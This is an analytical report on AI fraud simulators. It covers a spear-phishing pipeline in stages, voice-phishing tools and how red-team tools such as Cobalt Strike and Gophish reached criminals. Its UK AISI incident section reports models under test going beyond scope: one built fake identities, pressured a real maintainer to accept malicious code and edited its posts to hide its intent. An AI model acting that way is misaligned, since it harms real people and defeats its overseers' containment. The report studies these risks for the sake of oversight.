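# Dual-use review for AI tools that simulate fraud

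## What an AI fraud simulator is and how it works

A fraud simulator is a system that produces realistic fraud attempts, such as emails, phone calls, video meetings or chat messages, for authorised testing, training or research. Employers use simulators to learn which of their staff would give a password to a stranger, banks use them to test detection software, and researchers use them to measure how persuasive AI has become. Fake scam emails have been a routine part of corporate security training for years, but people wrote them and sent the same one to whole departments. A large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to write and converse, can now look up the recipient, write a message for that one person and continue the conversation if they reply.

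The fraud these tools simulate is mostly social engineering, which means manipulating a person, instead of breaking into a computer, to get money or data. Phishing uses a deceptive message to get credentials or money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and vishing uses a voice call. Some attacks add a deepfake, which is AI-made audio or video that passes for a real person. An organisation can test its defences with a red team, people or software that attack it with its permission to find weaknesses. A fraud simulator does the part of a red team's job that involves deceiving people, and it can target a whole workforce at once.

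Simulators are dual-use, meaning they can protect people or harm them with little or no change. For example, a simulated scam email that is convincing enough to train a careful accountant could also be used to defraud one.

### Who builds them

The most visible builders of AI fraud simulators are companies that sell security-awareness training. KnowBe4, a Florida firm that reports more than 70,000 customer organisations, announced a new kind of simulated vishing call on 30 July 2026 (KnowBe4, 2026). An AI voice calls an employee, holds a realistic conversation and tries to obtain data a real attacker would want, such as a PIN or an employee ID. The customer can give the caller a persona, make the call appear to come from a local number and build scenarios with several steps. The results feed into the company's Risk Score, a running measure of how exposed a customer's staff and AI agents are.

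Fraud simulators added voice later than email because vendors could simulate and track emails more easily at scale, according to Tarre (2026) in *KnowBe4 launches vishing simulations for staff training*. As a result, many organisations have little data on how their staff handle live callers. KnowBe4's announcement contains no results from the new feature, but it cites figures from other security companies. CrowdStrike counted a 442% rise in vishing between the first and second halves of 2024, and Verizon found employees 40% more likely to fall for simulated calls than for simulated emails. Greg Kras, KnowBe4's chief product officer, said that the organisations breached this year had faced "a patient, adaptive conversation that felt legitimate at every step", and that training against anything less would not prepare staff. A tool that could produce such a conversation would be equally useful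 to a fraudster.

Competitors sell similar products. CanIPhish offers AI calls with natural back-and-forth conversation. Brightside, a vendor with a stake in the comparison, lists itself and three others as able to clone a particular person's voice.

AI developers run simulations for a different reason, to learn what their own models could do if misused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its Mythos 5.1 model in a simulated influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" variant that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The campaign did not involve fraud, but the test worked like a fraud simulator in that a model tried to manipulate targets and testers scored it. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling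 and the targets were simulated.

Governments also test models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Mai (2026) gave each model a series of linked requests, much as a criminal working through a whole scheme would, to test how much it would help with romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. The institute ran 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026).

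Banks both use and build fraud simulators. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, admitted 27 projects from 20 banks and 14 technology firms to the second round of its generative AI sandbox, a supervised setting for trials (HKMA, 2025). Several participants planned to use AI to simulate attacks on their own defences against deepfake fraud.

Academic groups publish the most detail about how their simulators work. Some want to measure the attack, and others want test material for detection software. For example, the test set in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) mixes scam conversations that people posted online with 18 that ChatGPT 5.4 wrote to be hard cases.

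### The five stages of an email simulator

*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, published by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in February 2026, describes a tool of this second kind in unusual detail. The tool handles a spear-phishing campaign from start to finish in five stages. The researchers tested it on 101 volunteers.

It is designed to begin by compiling a list of targets from public records, news, social media and other web pages. In the trial, the researchers instead recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. They asked each volunteer for an affiliation and a field of work, and the tool imported the list. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the system would find victims unaided. The volunteers' answers also made the next stage easier, since they let the tool tell apart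 people with common names.

The second stage builds a profile of each named person. A language model with web search, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads public pages about the person, usually two to five, until it has enough information. It then summarizes the person's current projects, interests and collaborators. Security professionals call this kind of research open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The researchers themselves scored the profiles as accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases.

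Next, the tool gives a language model the profile, the current date and a prompt template with instructions on style, content and where to place the link. The model then writes a complete email, including the subject line. The template took people a lot of work to develop. It is more than 2,000 characters long and draws on research into persuasion, such as people's tendency to defer to authority and to hurry when places are scarce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails sent to volunteers. Researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending in one of the two AI groups, but the process was fully automated in the other.

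Sending is mostly routine infrastructure work. The tool delivers an email to each address on a list, with a link unique to the recipient so that it can record who clicked. This stage requires sender accounts, web domains and enough care with delivery that mail filters do not discard the test emails.

In the last stage, the tool learns from the results. It uses records of who clicked and when, along with the volunteers' written explanations of what convinced them or put them off, to calculate success rates by person, group and template. These can inform later templates and the choice of strategy. Heiding and colleagues call this a self-learning loop, and their diagram of it includes retraining the model on the outcomes. However, their trial compared four kinds of email and did not test whether any kind improved over successive rounds. Human experts wrote the templates for the trial, and the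 researchers list fine-tuning, the further training of a model on specialised examples, among their plans for later work. The trial did show that the tool could carry out the process from profiling a person to getting a click, with fully automated emails drawing clicks as often as emails by human experts, at 54% each.

### How voice and chat simulators differ

A phone call doesn't follow this order, because the simulator writes and delivers the message during the conversation, composing each line after hearing the employee's last reply. Besides a phone number and perhaps a profile, the system needs a goal, a persona and a voice. It records what the employee disclosed, whereas an email simulator would record a click.

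Unlike an AI simulator, the older test in KnowBe4's *Vishing Product Guide* follows a fixed script whatever the employee does. The customer supplies the staff's phone numbers, and a recorded or computer-read message asks for a PIN or similar number. An employee who enters the requested digits fails, and one who hangs up without entering anything passes. The system logs the length of the call, the template and the number of digits entered. KnowBe4 allows at most 12 answered test calls per person a year.

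A conversational caller can answer objections, which makes it both a better test and a more dangerous tool. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) relayed a warning from incident researchers that interactive attacks hold up much better than other kinds against automated controls. A mail filter can inspect a message before anyone reads it, but a call happens live. The department also relayed the researchers' account of a campaign in the first half of 2025, in which callers persuaded employees to give up credentials and approve an attacker's version of a legitimate business application. The victims' organisations later received extortion demands over the stolen data.

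Some voice products also handle the profiling stage. CanIPhish's *Voice Phishing Comprehensive Guide* lists personalisation from public sources, interaction tracking and call evidence as features.

Chat simulators can run without human targets. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), one language model plays the fraudster and another plays the victim, across ten types of fraud from a list published by China's Ministry of Public Security. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a genetic algorithm tests phishing messages on simulated victims, keeps the more successful versions, and derives the next generation from them. Unlike in the Heiding trial, the learning stage can run for many rounds, with no volunteers to recruit or protect. But a lure that fools a simulated victim may not fool a person, which is part of the reason Anthropic gave for not trusting its own score.

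The target can also be an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, rather than a stand-in for a person. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) directs fraud attempts at such agents and measures what they do in response and how much money they lose.

A simulator can also help a potential victim during a real conversation. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes ScamGPT-J, a language model fine-tuned on scam dialogues to predict what a scammer would write next. The prediction appears privately on the user's screen during a chat with a stranger. The model must imitate scammers well for this to work, because the user compares its predictions with the stranger's replies. If the replies keep resembling the predictions, the user has reason to stop. If the predictions look absurd beside the real messages, the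 stranger is probably harmless.

### A simulated attack beside a real one

Real fraud follows much the same steps as simulated fraud but continues after the simulation stops. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides an AI-enabled fraud into eight stages and applies them to a January 2024 case in Hong Kong. A finance employee joined a video conference with what looked like several familiar colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

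In this model, the attackers research the target, study how the person they will impersonate behaves, and produce the false voice or face. They choose the order in which to use different channels, apply psychological pressure, and leave the victim little time to check. After the victim pays or gives up credentials, the attackers hide the proceeds and may try to defraud the victim again. The model is a proposal, and Ashraf has coded only this one case with it, but it clearly shows where a simulation stops.

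A simulator can cover the first six stages, but it replaces the seventh, where a real victim loses something, with a harmless ending. Every link in the emails that Heiding and colleagues sent led to a survey about the study. The researchers had no account set up to receive money, so the study involved no laundering. They followed up with an explanation of what they had done, and advice on recognising phishing and removing personal details from the web, at the point where a fraudster would make a further demand.

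Permission also separates the two, though not cleanly. In a commercial test the employer authorises the attack, and the employee who picks up the phone may know only that tests happen. CanIPhish uses a double opt-in for its voice calls and lets people opt out. The volunteers in the Heiding trial had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not tell them beforehand that these would be phishing emails or that the tool would track clicks, since either fact would have put them on guard and undermined the test. The university's ethics board accepted the deception for that reason.

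These differences don't change how the email persuades. The simulated email relies on the same authority, relevance and urgency as the criminal one, because otherwise the test would measure the wrong thing. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* describes one attempt to build safety into the text itself. The prompts forbid real sensitive information, so abstract placeholders replace account details, verification codes, sums and web addresses, and the researchers rewrote the scenarios as fiction. This removes anything a criminal could use unaltered, but it keeps the structure of the conversation, and the placeholders are easy to fill in.

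Heiding and colleagues remark that a high-quality phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. If they are right, most of a simulator's safeguards must lie outside the software, in the contract, the landing page and the follow-up. Someone who takes the system without these safeguards has an attack tool, but it doesn't provide a way to collect the money. This is a serious obstacle, because receiving stolen funds and moving them out of reach takes accounts, accomplices and experience that a simulator doesn't supply.

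### The parts that could pass to an outsider

Capability transfer happens when an unauthorised person gains the ability to commit fraud from a simulator's code, model, data, infrastructure or published method. It doesn't require stealing the whole system, because its parts can be used separately, though some are much more useful on their own than others.

| Part | What it contains | Use to an outsider without the rest |
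|---|---|---|
| Templates and prompts | Instructions that turn a profile into a persuasive message or a call | High for anyone with access to a capable general model |
| Tuned model weights | The numbers that make up a model after extra training on scam dialogue | High if the model is good, since the holder can run it privately |
| Records of what worked | Response rates by type of lure; individual test results | Low for general rates, high for named results from one organisation |
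| Cloned voices | A synthetic copy of a particular person's speech | High against that person's colleagues or family, otherwise slight |
| Sending infrastructure | Phone numbers, sender domains, customer accounts | High, until the vendor shuts it off |
| Published method | A description of the stages and how they connect | Moderate; the reader must still build the system |

Prompts are the easiest part of a simulator to copy. An outsider with a good template and an ordinary language model subscription can reproduce most of the writing stage. Heiding and colleagues withheld the final template and the source code because of the potential for misuse, but they named the models and explained how the parts fit together. They estimate that the tool took roughly 260 hours to develop, which gives some idea of how much time the code would save someone who otherwise had only the article.

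Weights matter because no company can cut off a criminal who has them, whereas a commercial service can close a criminal's account. The value of particular weights depends on the training material. Tan and colleagues started with 90 conversations that ChatGPT had generated from screenshots of real scam messages and from hand-made scenarios. They had a cheaper model produce ten variants of each, corrected or discarded the poor ones, and ended with 902 conversations. A fraud gang with a year of its own chat logs would have better data. The proper measure is marginal uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from a tool over the best alternative already available. For a small imitation model, the gain to an established gang may be close to nothing. An outsider could also use the training conversations separately to tune a newer model.

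Records of which simulated attacks worked include general findings, which vendors already publish, and results in a customer's account, which are far more sensitive. KnowBe4 (2025) reported in an October press release that simulated emails appearing to come from internal departments, especially HR and IT, drew the most interaction. Most fraudsters could have guessed this. But KnowBe4 also lets an administrator download a list of all users who have failed any of its scripted voice tests. An outsider who obtained that file could identify the employees most likely to comply with a fraudulent caller.

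A cloned voice is useful against only a few people, but it may be very useful against them. Brightside argues that employees learn to recognise the impersonation of an executive by hearing a familiar voice make an odd request, and that a generic AI voice does not have the same effect. If so, the stored clone would be just as useful to an impostor who calls the same office. Video raises the same concern. KnowBe4 (2025) announced custom deepfake training in December 2025, and its current product can feature a customer's own leader, which requires recordings or images of that leader. An attacker might be able to make a similar clone from public speeches, so the stored clone helps attackers most when the person they impersonate rarely appears in public.

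An outsider could probably start using the sending infrastructure more quickly than any other part. Customers often set their mail filters to let a vendor's test messages through, so messages from a hijacked account may reach inboxes that ordinary criminal mail does not. The sending infrastructure is also the easiest part for a vendor to take back, because closing the account cuts off access, while nobody can recall a leaked prompt, a copied set of weights or a published article.

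### What a review would have to decide

At present the maker usually decides what to build and what to release. Outsiders did review the Heiding trial, with the ethics board looking at how participants were treated and whether the study used more personal information than it needed. But the researchers themselves decided to keep the code back, and a team with different views could have posted it. In Hong Kong a selection committee that included three professors advised on the banks' proposals, but HKMA ranked them by innovation, technical complexity and potential value to the industry. Employers who buy voice tests consent on behalf of their own organisations. These checks protect participants, banks and customers, but none covers strangers who might later be defrauded with a copied simulator.

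A dual-use review is a check, by someone other than the maker, of whether the benefits of building, selling or publishing something dual-use justify its risks, and on what conditions. Whether makers of fraud simulators should have to pass one depends partly on when it would take place. Before construction, reviewers would have only a plan to judge, but only then could they prevent a set of model weights from existing at all. Before a sale, the buyer's identity and the controls on the account would matter more than the code. Before publication, reviewers could assess each part separately and allow an article to appear without its prompts, which Heiding and colleagues voluntarily left out of theirs.

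The reviewer might be a university board with no stake in the project, an industry body or a government agency, and it might have the power to forbid the work or only to advise. Someone would also have to decide what needs review, because a carelessly worded rule meant to cover conversational calls to thousands of employees could also cover a lecturer who asks a chatbot for one fake invoice to show a class.

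## How attack tools built for defence have reached criminals

Fraud simulators that can hold a conversation are recent, but red teams have used software that imitates attacks for well over a decade, and criminals have obtained a good deal of it. Some cracked the paid programs, and others downloaded the free ones. At least one phishing page loaded its images from a simulation vendor's storage. An iPhone hacking kit was found with a surveillance company's customer, then with suspected spies, then with thieves. In July 2026, a model under test targeted strangers on the open internet with no criminal involved.

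The evidence for these cases is uneven. Security companies supply most of it, and they sell protection against the things they describe.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Red teams use Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, to imitate an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network. They place a small program called a beacon on one computer, and it reports to a server they control. The beacon lets them explore the network and operate the computer remotely, which an extortion gang also needs to do.

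Customer vetting means checking, before giving access, who a buyer is and whether they are entitled to attack the target they name. Fortra, the security firm that bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, vets its buyers. But vetting only affects people who apply for a licence. Criminals instead cracked older versions to run without one and downloaded the copies from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

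The gang that attacked Ireland's public health service in 2021 used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet from a phishing email, and the intruders spent weeks moving from that computer into one hospital after another. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes the attack and estimates that criminals tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years. Microsoft also found state-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies. In 2022, attackers used Cobalt Strike against the government of Costa Rica.

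In March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, permission to act against the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The tool's beacon, the program that runs on a compromised computer, is useless to its operator without a server to report to. The three partners therefore look for those servers and notify the internet providers and national response teams that can take them offline. Each takedown cuts the operator off from every computer that reports to that server.

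The largest single action came in July 2024, when Operation Morpheus flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%). Britain's National Crime Agency led the three-year investigation with police from six other countries. In March 2025, Fortra reported that the partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains, and that the average time to remove a malicious server after finding it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra also reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

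That figure deserves some caution. Fortra, which owns the product, made the count itself and gave a percentage without the starting or final number of copies. It could count only copies that someone had observed, so any that criminals had hidden better would seem to have gone. A large fall is still plausible, because Microsoft also reported a steep drop in infected addresses soon after the partners began using the court order, although it gave no number.

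It is unclear whether the criminals gave up or changed tools, but free substitutes existed. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, by Hilt and Zahravi of the security company Trend Micro, lists fifteen open-source red-team tools that state-backed groups have used in recent years. One of them, Sliver, is a control framework that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. But the list gives no counts or adoption dates, so it can't show whether the takedowns pushed anybody towards Sliver or whether those groups were using it anyway. The 80% figure covers only one pirated product, so it doesn't show that attacks fell by 80%.

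The campaign to clean up after one leaked program also needed a court order, Microsoft's resources and police forces in seven countries, and it was still going on two years later. A small firm selling simulated scam calls could not count on the same response if its tool leaked.

### Free phishing kits

Criminals can use open-source tools without cracking them. Anyone can install Gophish, a free kit for phishing tests, on a server and use it to email a list of people. It does roughly the same job as the sending stage of the simulators described earlier.

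In 2024 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found someone using Gophish in a real phishing campaign against Russian-speaking users. The emails linked to malicious Word documents or to web pages, some of which imitated the social network VK. Both routes installed a remote-access program on the victim's computer after the victim took a further step. One of the two programs used was new to Talos, which named it PowerRAT. The other, DCRAT, was already well known and can steal passwords, files and financial information.

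The evidence that Gophish was involved is good. Talos found Gophish running on the server behind the malicious links, and the header of a sample email showed that it came from the same server. Talos did not identify the attacker or report how many people fell for the emails.

Gophish probably didn't help the attacker much, though this is harder to tell. Talos found unfinished sections in PowerRAT and concluded that the attacker was still developing it. Someone who can write their own remote-access program can also find a way to send emails, so Gophish may have saved them only a few hours. A beginner would have gained more from it, but would also have had to find the malware somewhere.

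Hilt and Zahravi describe Water Dybbuk, a campaign by a group that practised business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email account to steal its money. The group sent an email attachment that led selected victims to a phishing page, where they typed in their usernames and passwords. The page ran on Evilginx2, an open-source tool written for red teams. Evilginx2 is a closer match to a fraud simulator than Gophish or Cobalt Strike, since it was part of the deception itself.

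Hilt and Zahravi also describe how open release helps defenders, who can read a public attack tool's code, learn its techniques and write detection rules before an attacker uses it against them. The Gophish campaign fits this argument, because Talos knew the kit and could recognise it on the attacker's server. But Hilt and Zahravi point out that an attacker using a common tool can hide among the legitimate testers who use it.

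Whichever effect is larger, release can't be undone. The court order against Cobalt Strike covered unauthorised copies, but Gophish is open source, so it has no unauthorised copies for a similar order to target.

### AI frameworks for penetration testing

Penetration testing is the authorised attempt to break into a computer system. In 2025, two frameworks appeared that use a language model to do much of this work. Both attracted alarming coverage within weeks. The coverage did not distinguish between a tool being available, being downloaded, being tried by criminals and harming someone.

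Cyberspike, a group based in China, published the first of these frameworks, Villager, on 23 July 2025 on the Python Package Index, the standard public repository of Python software. A user types an objective in ordinary words, and Villager breaks it into tasks, picks a tool for each, checks whether the step worked, and plans again if it didn't. It uses DeepSeek's models for planning. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads in its first two months and warned of a "realistic risk" that criminals would adopt the tool as they had Cobalt Strike. Both work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents.

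Ten thousand downloads is a weak measure of interest, criminal or otherwise, because the same person may download a package many times, and automated mirrors and security scanners also fetch copies. The article appeared 50 days after the release, so the average was about 200 downloads a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw a little over 200 every three days during their investigation. Much of the total must therefore have come in a burst at another time. The Hacker News reported nearly 11,000 downloads a few days later.

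Regalado and Rousseau also wrote that finding the framework "in active use on VirusTotal" confirmed that AI-run attack tools were already in the wild. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal for scanning. An upload shows that somebody had the file and either wondered about it or wanted to know whether antivirus programs would catch it. It doesn't show that anyone used the file in an attack, and the article names no victim.

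Regalado and Rousseau did find good reason to distrust Villager's maker, Cyberspike. Its earlier product, from 2023, had surveillance functions that included logging keystrokes, taking over webcams and compromising Discord accounts. They compared the product's files with those of AsyncRAT, a remote-access program that has been public on GitHub since 2019 and is popular with attackers, and found the same binaries. They say DCRAT, the program in the Gophish campaign, is also descended from AsyncRAT. The registered company behind Cyberspike had no website and almost no trace of ordinary business. Villager also wipes its activity logs after a day, which is strange for a professional testing tool because clients pay for a record of what happened.

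All this makes it doubtful that Villager was really built for defence. A reviewer who considered only the maker's stated purpose, red teaming, might have approved it.

The evidence is stronger for the second framework, HexStrike AI. According to The Hacker News, the security company Check Point reported in 2025 that threat actors were attempting to use it to exploit newly disclosed software flaws. Unlike a download count, this is evidence of criminal intent. But criminals' discussion of a tool and attempts to use it don't show that a break-in succeeded, and The Hacker News did not report any victims or the number of attempts.

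Some records nevertheless report harm on the basis of downloads alone. An incident monitor run by the OECD classes Villager as an AI incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than as a hazard. The entry, *Chinese AI Tool 'Villager' Automates and Scales Cyberattacks*, reasons that wide adoption, "including by likely threat actors", directly leads to harm, but it identifies no attack. An AI model wrote the entry, and the OECD attaches a notice that the monitor's contents are not its official views. Using a count of such entries to judge how dangerous these tools are would treat predicted harm as harm that has already happened.

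Villager and HexStrike AI may well have contributed to break-ins since the 2025 reports, but it would be hard to tell, because an attacker who runs ordinary hacking tools through an AI framework leaves much the same traces as one who runs them by hand. The reports establish only that the frameworks were easy to get and that some criminals were interested in them.

### A real phishing page with a simulator's pictures

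Only one case here directly involves a phishing simulation vendor, and it is the smallest. IRONSCALES's *The Phishing Simulation Platform That Powered a Real Attack* describes an email that promised an accounts specialist at a regional healthcare organisation a document about a salary adjustment. The email included the target's full name and job title, and led to a page that imitated an Adobe document viewer and then asked for login details. The page's images came from a cloud storage folder, or "bucket", belonging to CanIPhish, the vendor whose AI-voiced test calls came up earlier.

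IRONSCALES, which sells email protection, calls this the weaponising of security training infrastructure, but its own account supports a milder description. It says the attacker may simply have linked to publicly accessible files, as anyone can with a picture on another website, or may have got into the bucket through faulty permissions. There is no sign that the attacker had a CanIPhish account or access to its templates or AI caller. The attacker sent the email through SendGrid, a commercial mailing service, and hosted the page on a free website builder.

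IRONSCALES warns that if the exception that lets test emails past a customer's mail filter covers everything at the vendor's web addresses, an attacker who links to material stored there may benefit too. It suggests limiting the exception to particular campaigns and dates. The exception would have done little for the sender in this attack, because the email did not come from CanIPhish. It could have helped only if a filter assessed the page by the source of its pictures.

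The case comes from one company's report, which gives no evidence about what would happen if someone stole a simulator. It does show that attackers can use a vendor's storage, domains and customer exceptions even without stealing the software.

### An iPhone kit that changed hands

Coruna is a set of tools for breaking into iPhones through a web page. Its makers presumably meant it for spying, not for testing defences, and it has no direct connection with phishing tests. It is relevant here because Google tracked it across three very different users within one year, which is rare for a tool intended for a restricted group.

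*Coruna* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a software flaw. Together they made five complete routes into iPhones running system versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. In February 2025 Google captured parts of one route in use by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer the kit appeared on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group aimed it at selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year a financially motivated group operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner was.

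The last group changed the kit's purpose as well as its targets. The program it left on the phone searched notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account" and could load modules aimed at 18 cryptocurrency apps. Google said it would not expect this from a surveillance vendor. So the criminals had kept the expensive exploits and added their own theft software. In one instance they carelessly deployed a debugging version that left the exploits' code names visible, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

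Google does not know how the kit travelled. It says only that the pattern suggests an active market in second-hand exploits.

The origin of the Coruna kit is also uncertain. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, said it bore the hallmarks of modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes this and relays a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, said anonymously that the company's hacking division had developed Coruna at least in part. Schneier adds that an employee of that division seems to have sold it to the Russian government. Cole later told Help Net Security, more cautiously, that the kit had "similarities to frameworks" from actors affiliated with the US government. Similar code can come from a shared author, a shared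 supplier or a copy, so the US origin remains a serious suspicion that no one has publicly proven.

The better-known precedent is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread the following month.

Coruna does not seem to be an isolated case among iPhone kits. Two weeks after its first report on Coruna, Google published another on DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that several threat actors had adopted, according to Malpedia's public malware catalogue (*Coruna*, 2026).

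Selling a tool only to screened, or at least high-paying, customers does not guarantee that it will stay with them. But a leaked exploit becomes less useful as vendors fix the flaws it relies on. Coruna doesn't work on the current version of iOS, and Apple had fixed most of the flaws before the crypto thieves started using it. Their victims were people who had not updated their phones.

### A test that reached strangers

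In each case so far, someone with bad intentions obtained a tool. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead had an accident on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system.

UK AISI ran a hacking challenge inside a simulated network 122 times to measure how well seven AI models could solve it. It deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the runs, a model took actions on the live internet that were outside the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

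In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 used methods a fraud investigator would recognise to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the change, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

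Several things made this more likely. Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the model to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. The institute had not forbidden social engineering, because it had not thought it needed to, and no one was watching the runs live. But the model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute's researchers then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had understood what it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding facts such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model carry on with a simulated internet. With up to 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every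 sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Yet when they stopped and asked it, after about four edits it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

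| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

These rates may be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra asserted in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. The researchers could not tell whether these models had improved or had become better at spotting the test.

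For a fraud simulator, the model's stated justification matters more than the percentages. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character, on weak evidence such as a project file addressed to AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. A model that runs a vishing test starts from a similar assumption, which is usually right because the employer has agreed to the calls. It needs to detect when the assumption is wrong, for example when an employee's old number now belongs to a stranger, or when the person who answers gives the name of a colleague at another company. The July runs suggest that a model focused on finishing its task may explain such signs away.

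Unlike a hacking challenge, a fraud simulator also needs a way to reach people. The institute responded by building finer controls on network access and monitoring runs as they happen, on the principle that containment should not depend on the model's good behaviour. For a simulator, the equivalent would be a list of permitted phone numbers and addresses, stored where the model can't change it.

A model left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created there, and models in later runs found and used them. Criminals could have found them too, so the incident came close to capability transfer. The institute worked with GitHub to remove the material.

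A similar failure had already occurred elsewhere. Anthropic reported four incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built, in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The safeguard in these tests was the false statement in the models' instructions.

### From hacking tools to fraud simulators

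None of these cases is a leak of a generative fraud simulator. The closest is the CanIPhish page, where a handful of pictures reached the attacker. The argument that criminals could obtain a simulator therefore rests on comparison with these cases, and that comparison is stronger for some parts of a simulator than for others.

| Part of a simulator | Closest precedent | Where the comparison weakens |
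|---|---|---|
| Tuned model weights | Cracked Cobalt Strike | A stolen model can run on a private machine, with no control server for police to find |
| Code and templates | Gophish, Evilginx2 | Their makers released them on purpose |
| Sending infrastructure | CanIPhish's storage | The attacker used pictures, not a sending account |
| The running system | The UK AISI incident | The task was hacking, and the model turned to deception unasked |
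| Cloned voices and staff test results | None of these | |

The comparison with fraud simulators is strongest on how copies spread. Fortra vetted Cobalt Strike's customers, but criminals still obtained the tool because customers received software that someone could copy. Most commercial fraud simulators run on the vendor's computers, so customers have no copy to crack, and a criminal would have to hijack an account or deceive the vendor. Public research code and downloaded model weights are at least as easy to copy as Cobalt Strike was.

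The precedents are less useful for predicting how long the damage lasts. Apple could fix the flaws that Coruna exploited, and each update protected some phones. Software updates can't protect people from a convincing call from someone posing as their boss, so a good script from a stolen simulator might keep working for years. However, ordinary AI models improve so quickly that a stolen one may soon be worse than what any subscriber can get, and the thief would then gain nothing by keeping it.

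A leaked fraud simulator would also be harder to detect. Fortra could count cracked copies because the beacons' servers were visible from outside, and Talos could recognise Gophish on the attacker's server. An email carries no such mark of the model that wrote it, so a bank might receive thousands of scam messages from a stolen simulator and have no way to distinguish them from messages written with any other model. The first sign of a leak might be a seller's advertisement or a confession, so a lack of reports would be poor evidence that no simulator had leaked.

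These cases are also a biased sample, because Cobalt Strike and Coruna are famous for having leaked. Nobody publishes a report on a red-team product that has stayed with its customers for ten years, and without a count of those products we can't say what fraction of attack tools leak. The cases show that tools leak by several ordinary routes, and that a determined owner can reverse some of the damage when it has a court, police and visible servers to work with, but they don't show how large the risk is.

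## How much a simulator would help a fraudster

A stolen simulator can add far less to a fraudster's abilities than its performance suggests, so it helps to calculate the gain explicitly.

### A formula for uplift

Suppose a fraudster approaches N targets. A share p of them lose money, each loss brings in v, each attempt costs c, and setting up the operation costs a fixed sum F. Then:

Profit = N(pv − c) − F

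Uplift = profit with the tool − profit with the best alternative

If the fraudster would approach the same people for the same sums either way, the uplift splits into three parts. With 1 for the tool and 0 for the alternative:

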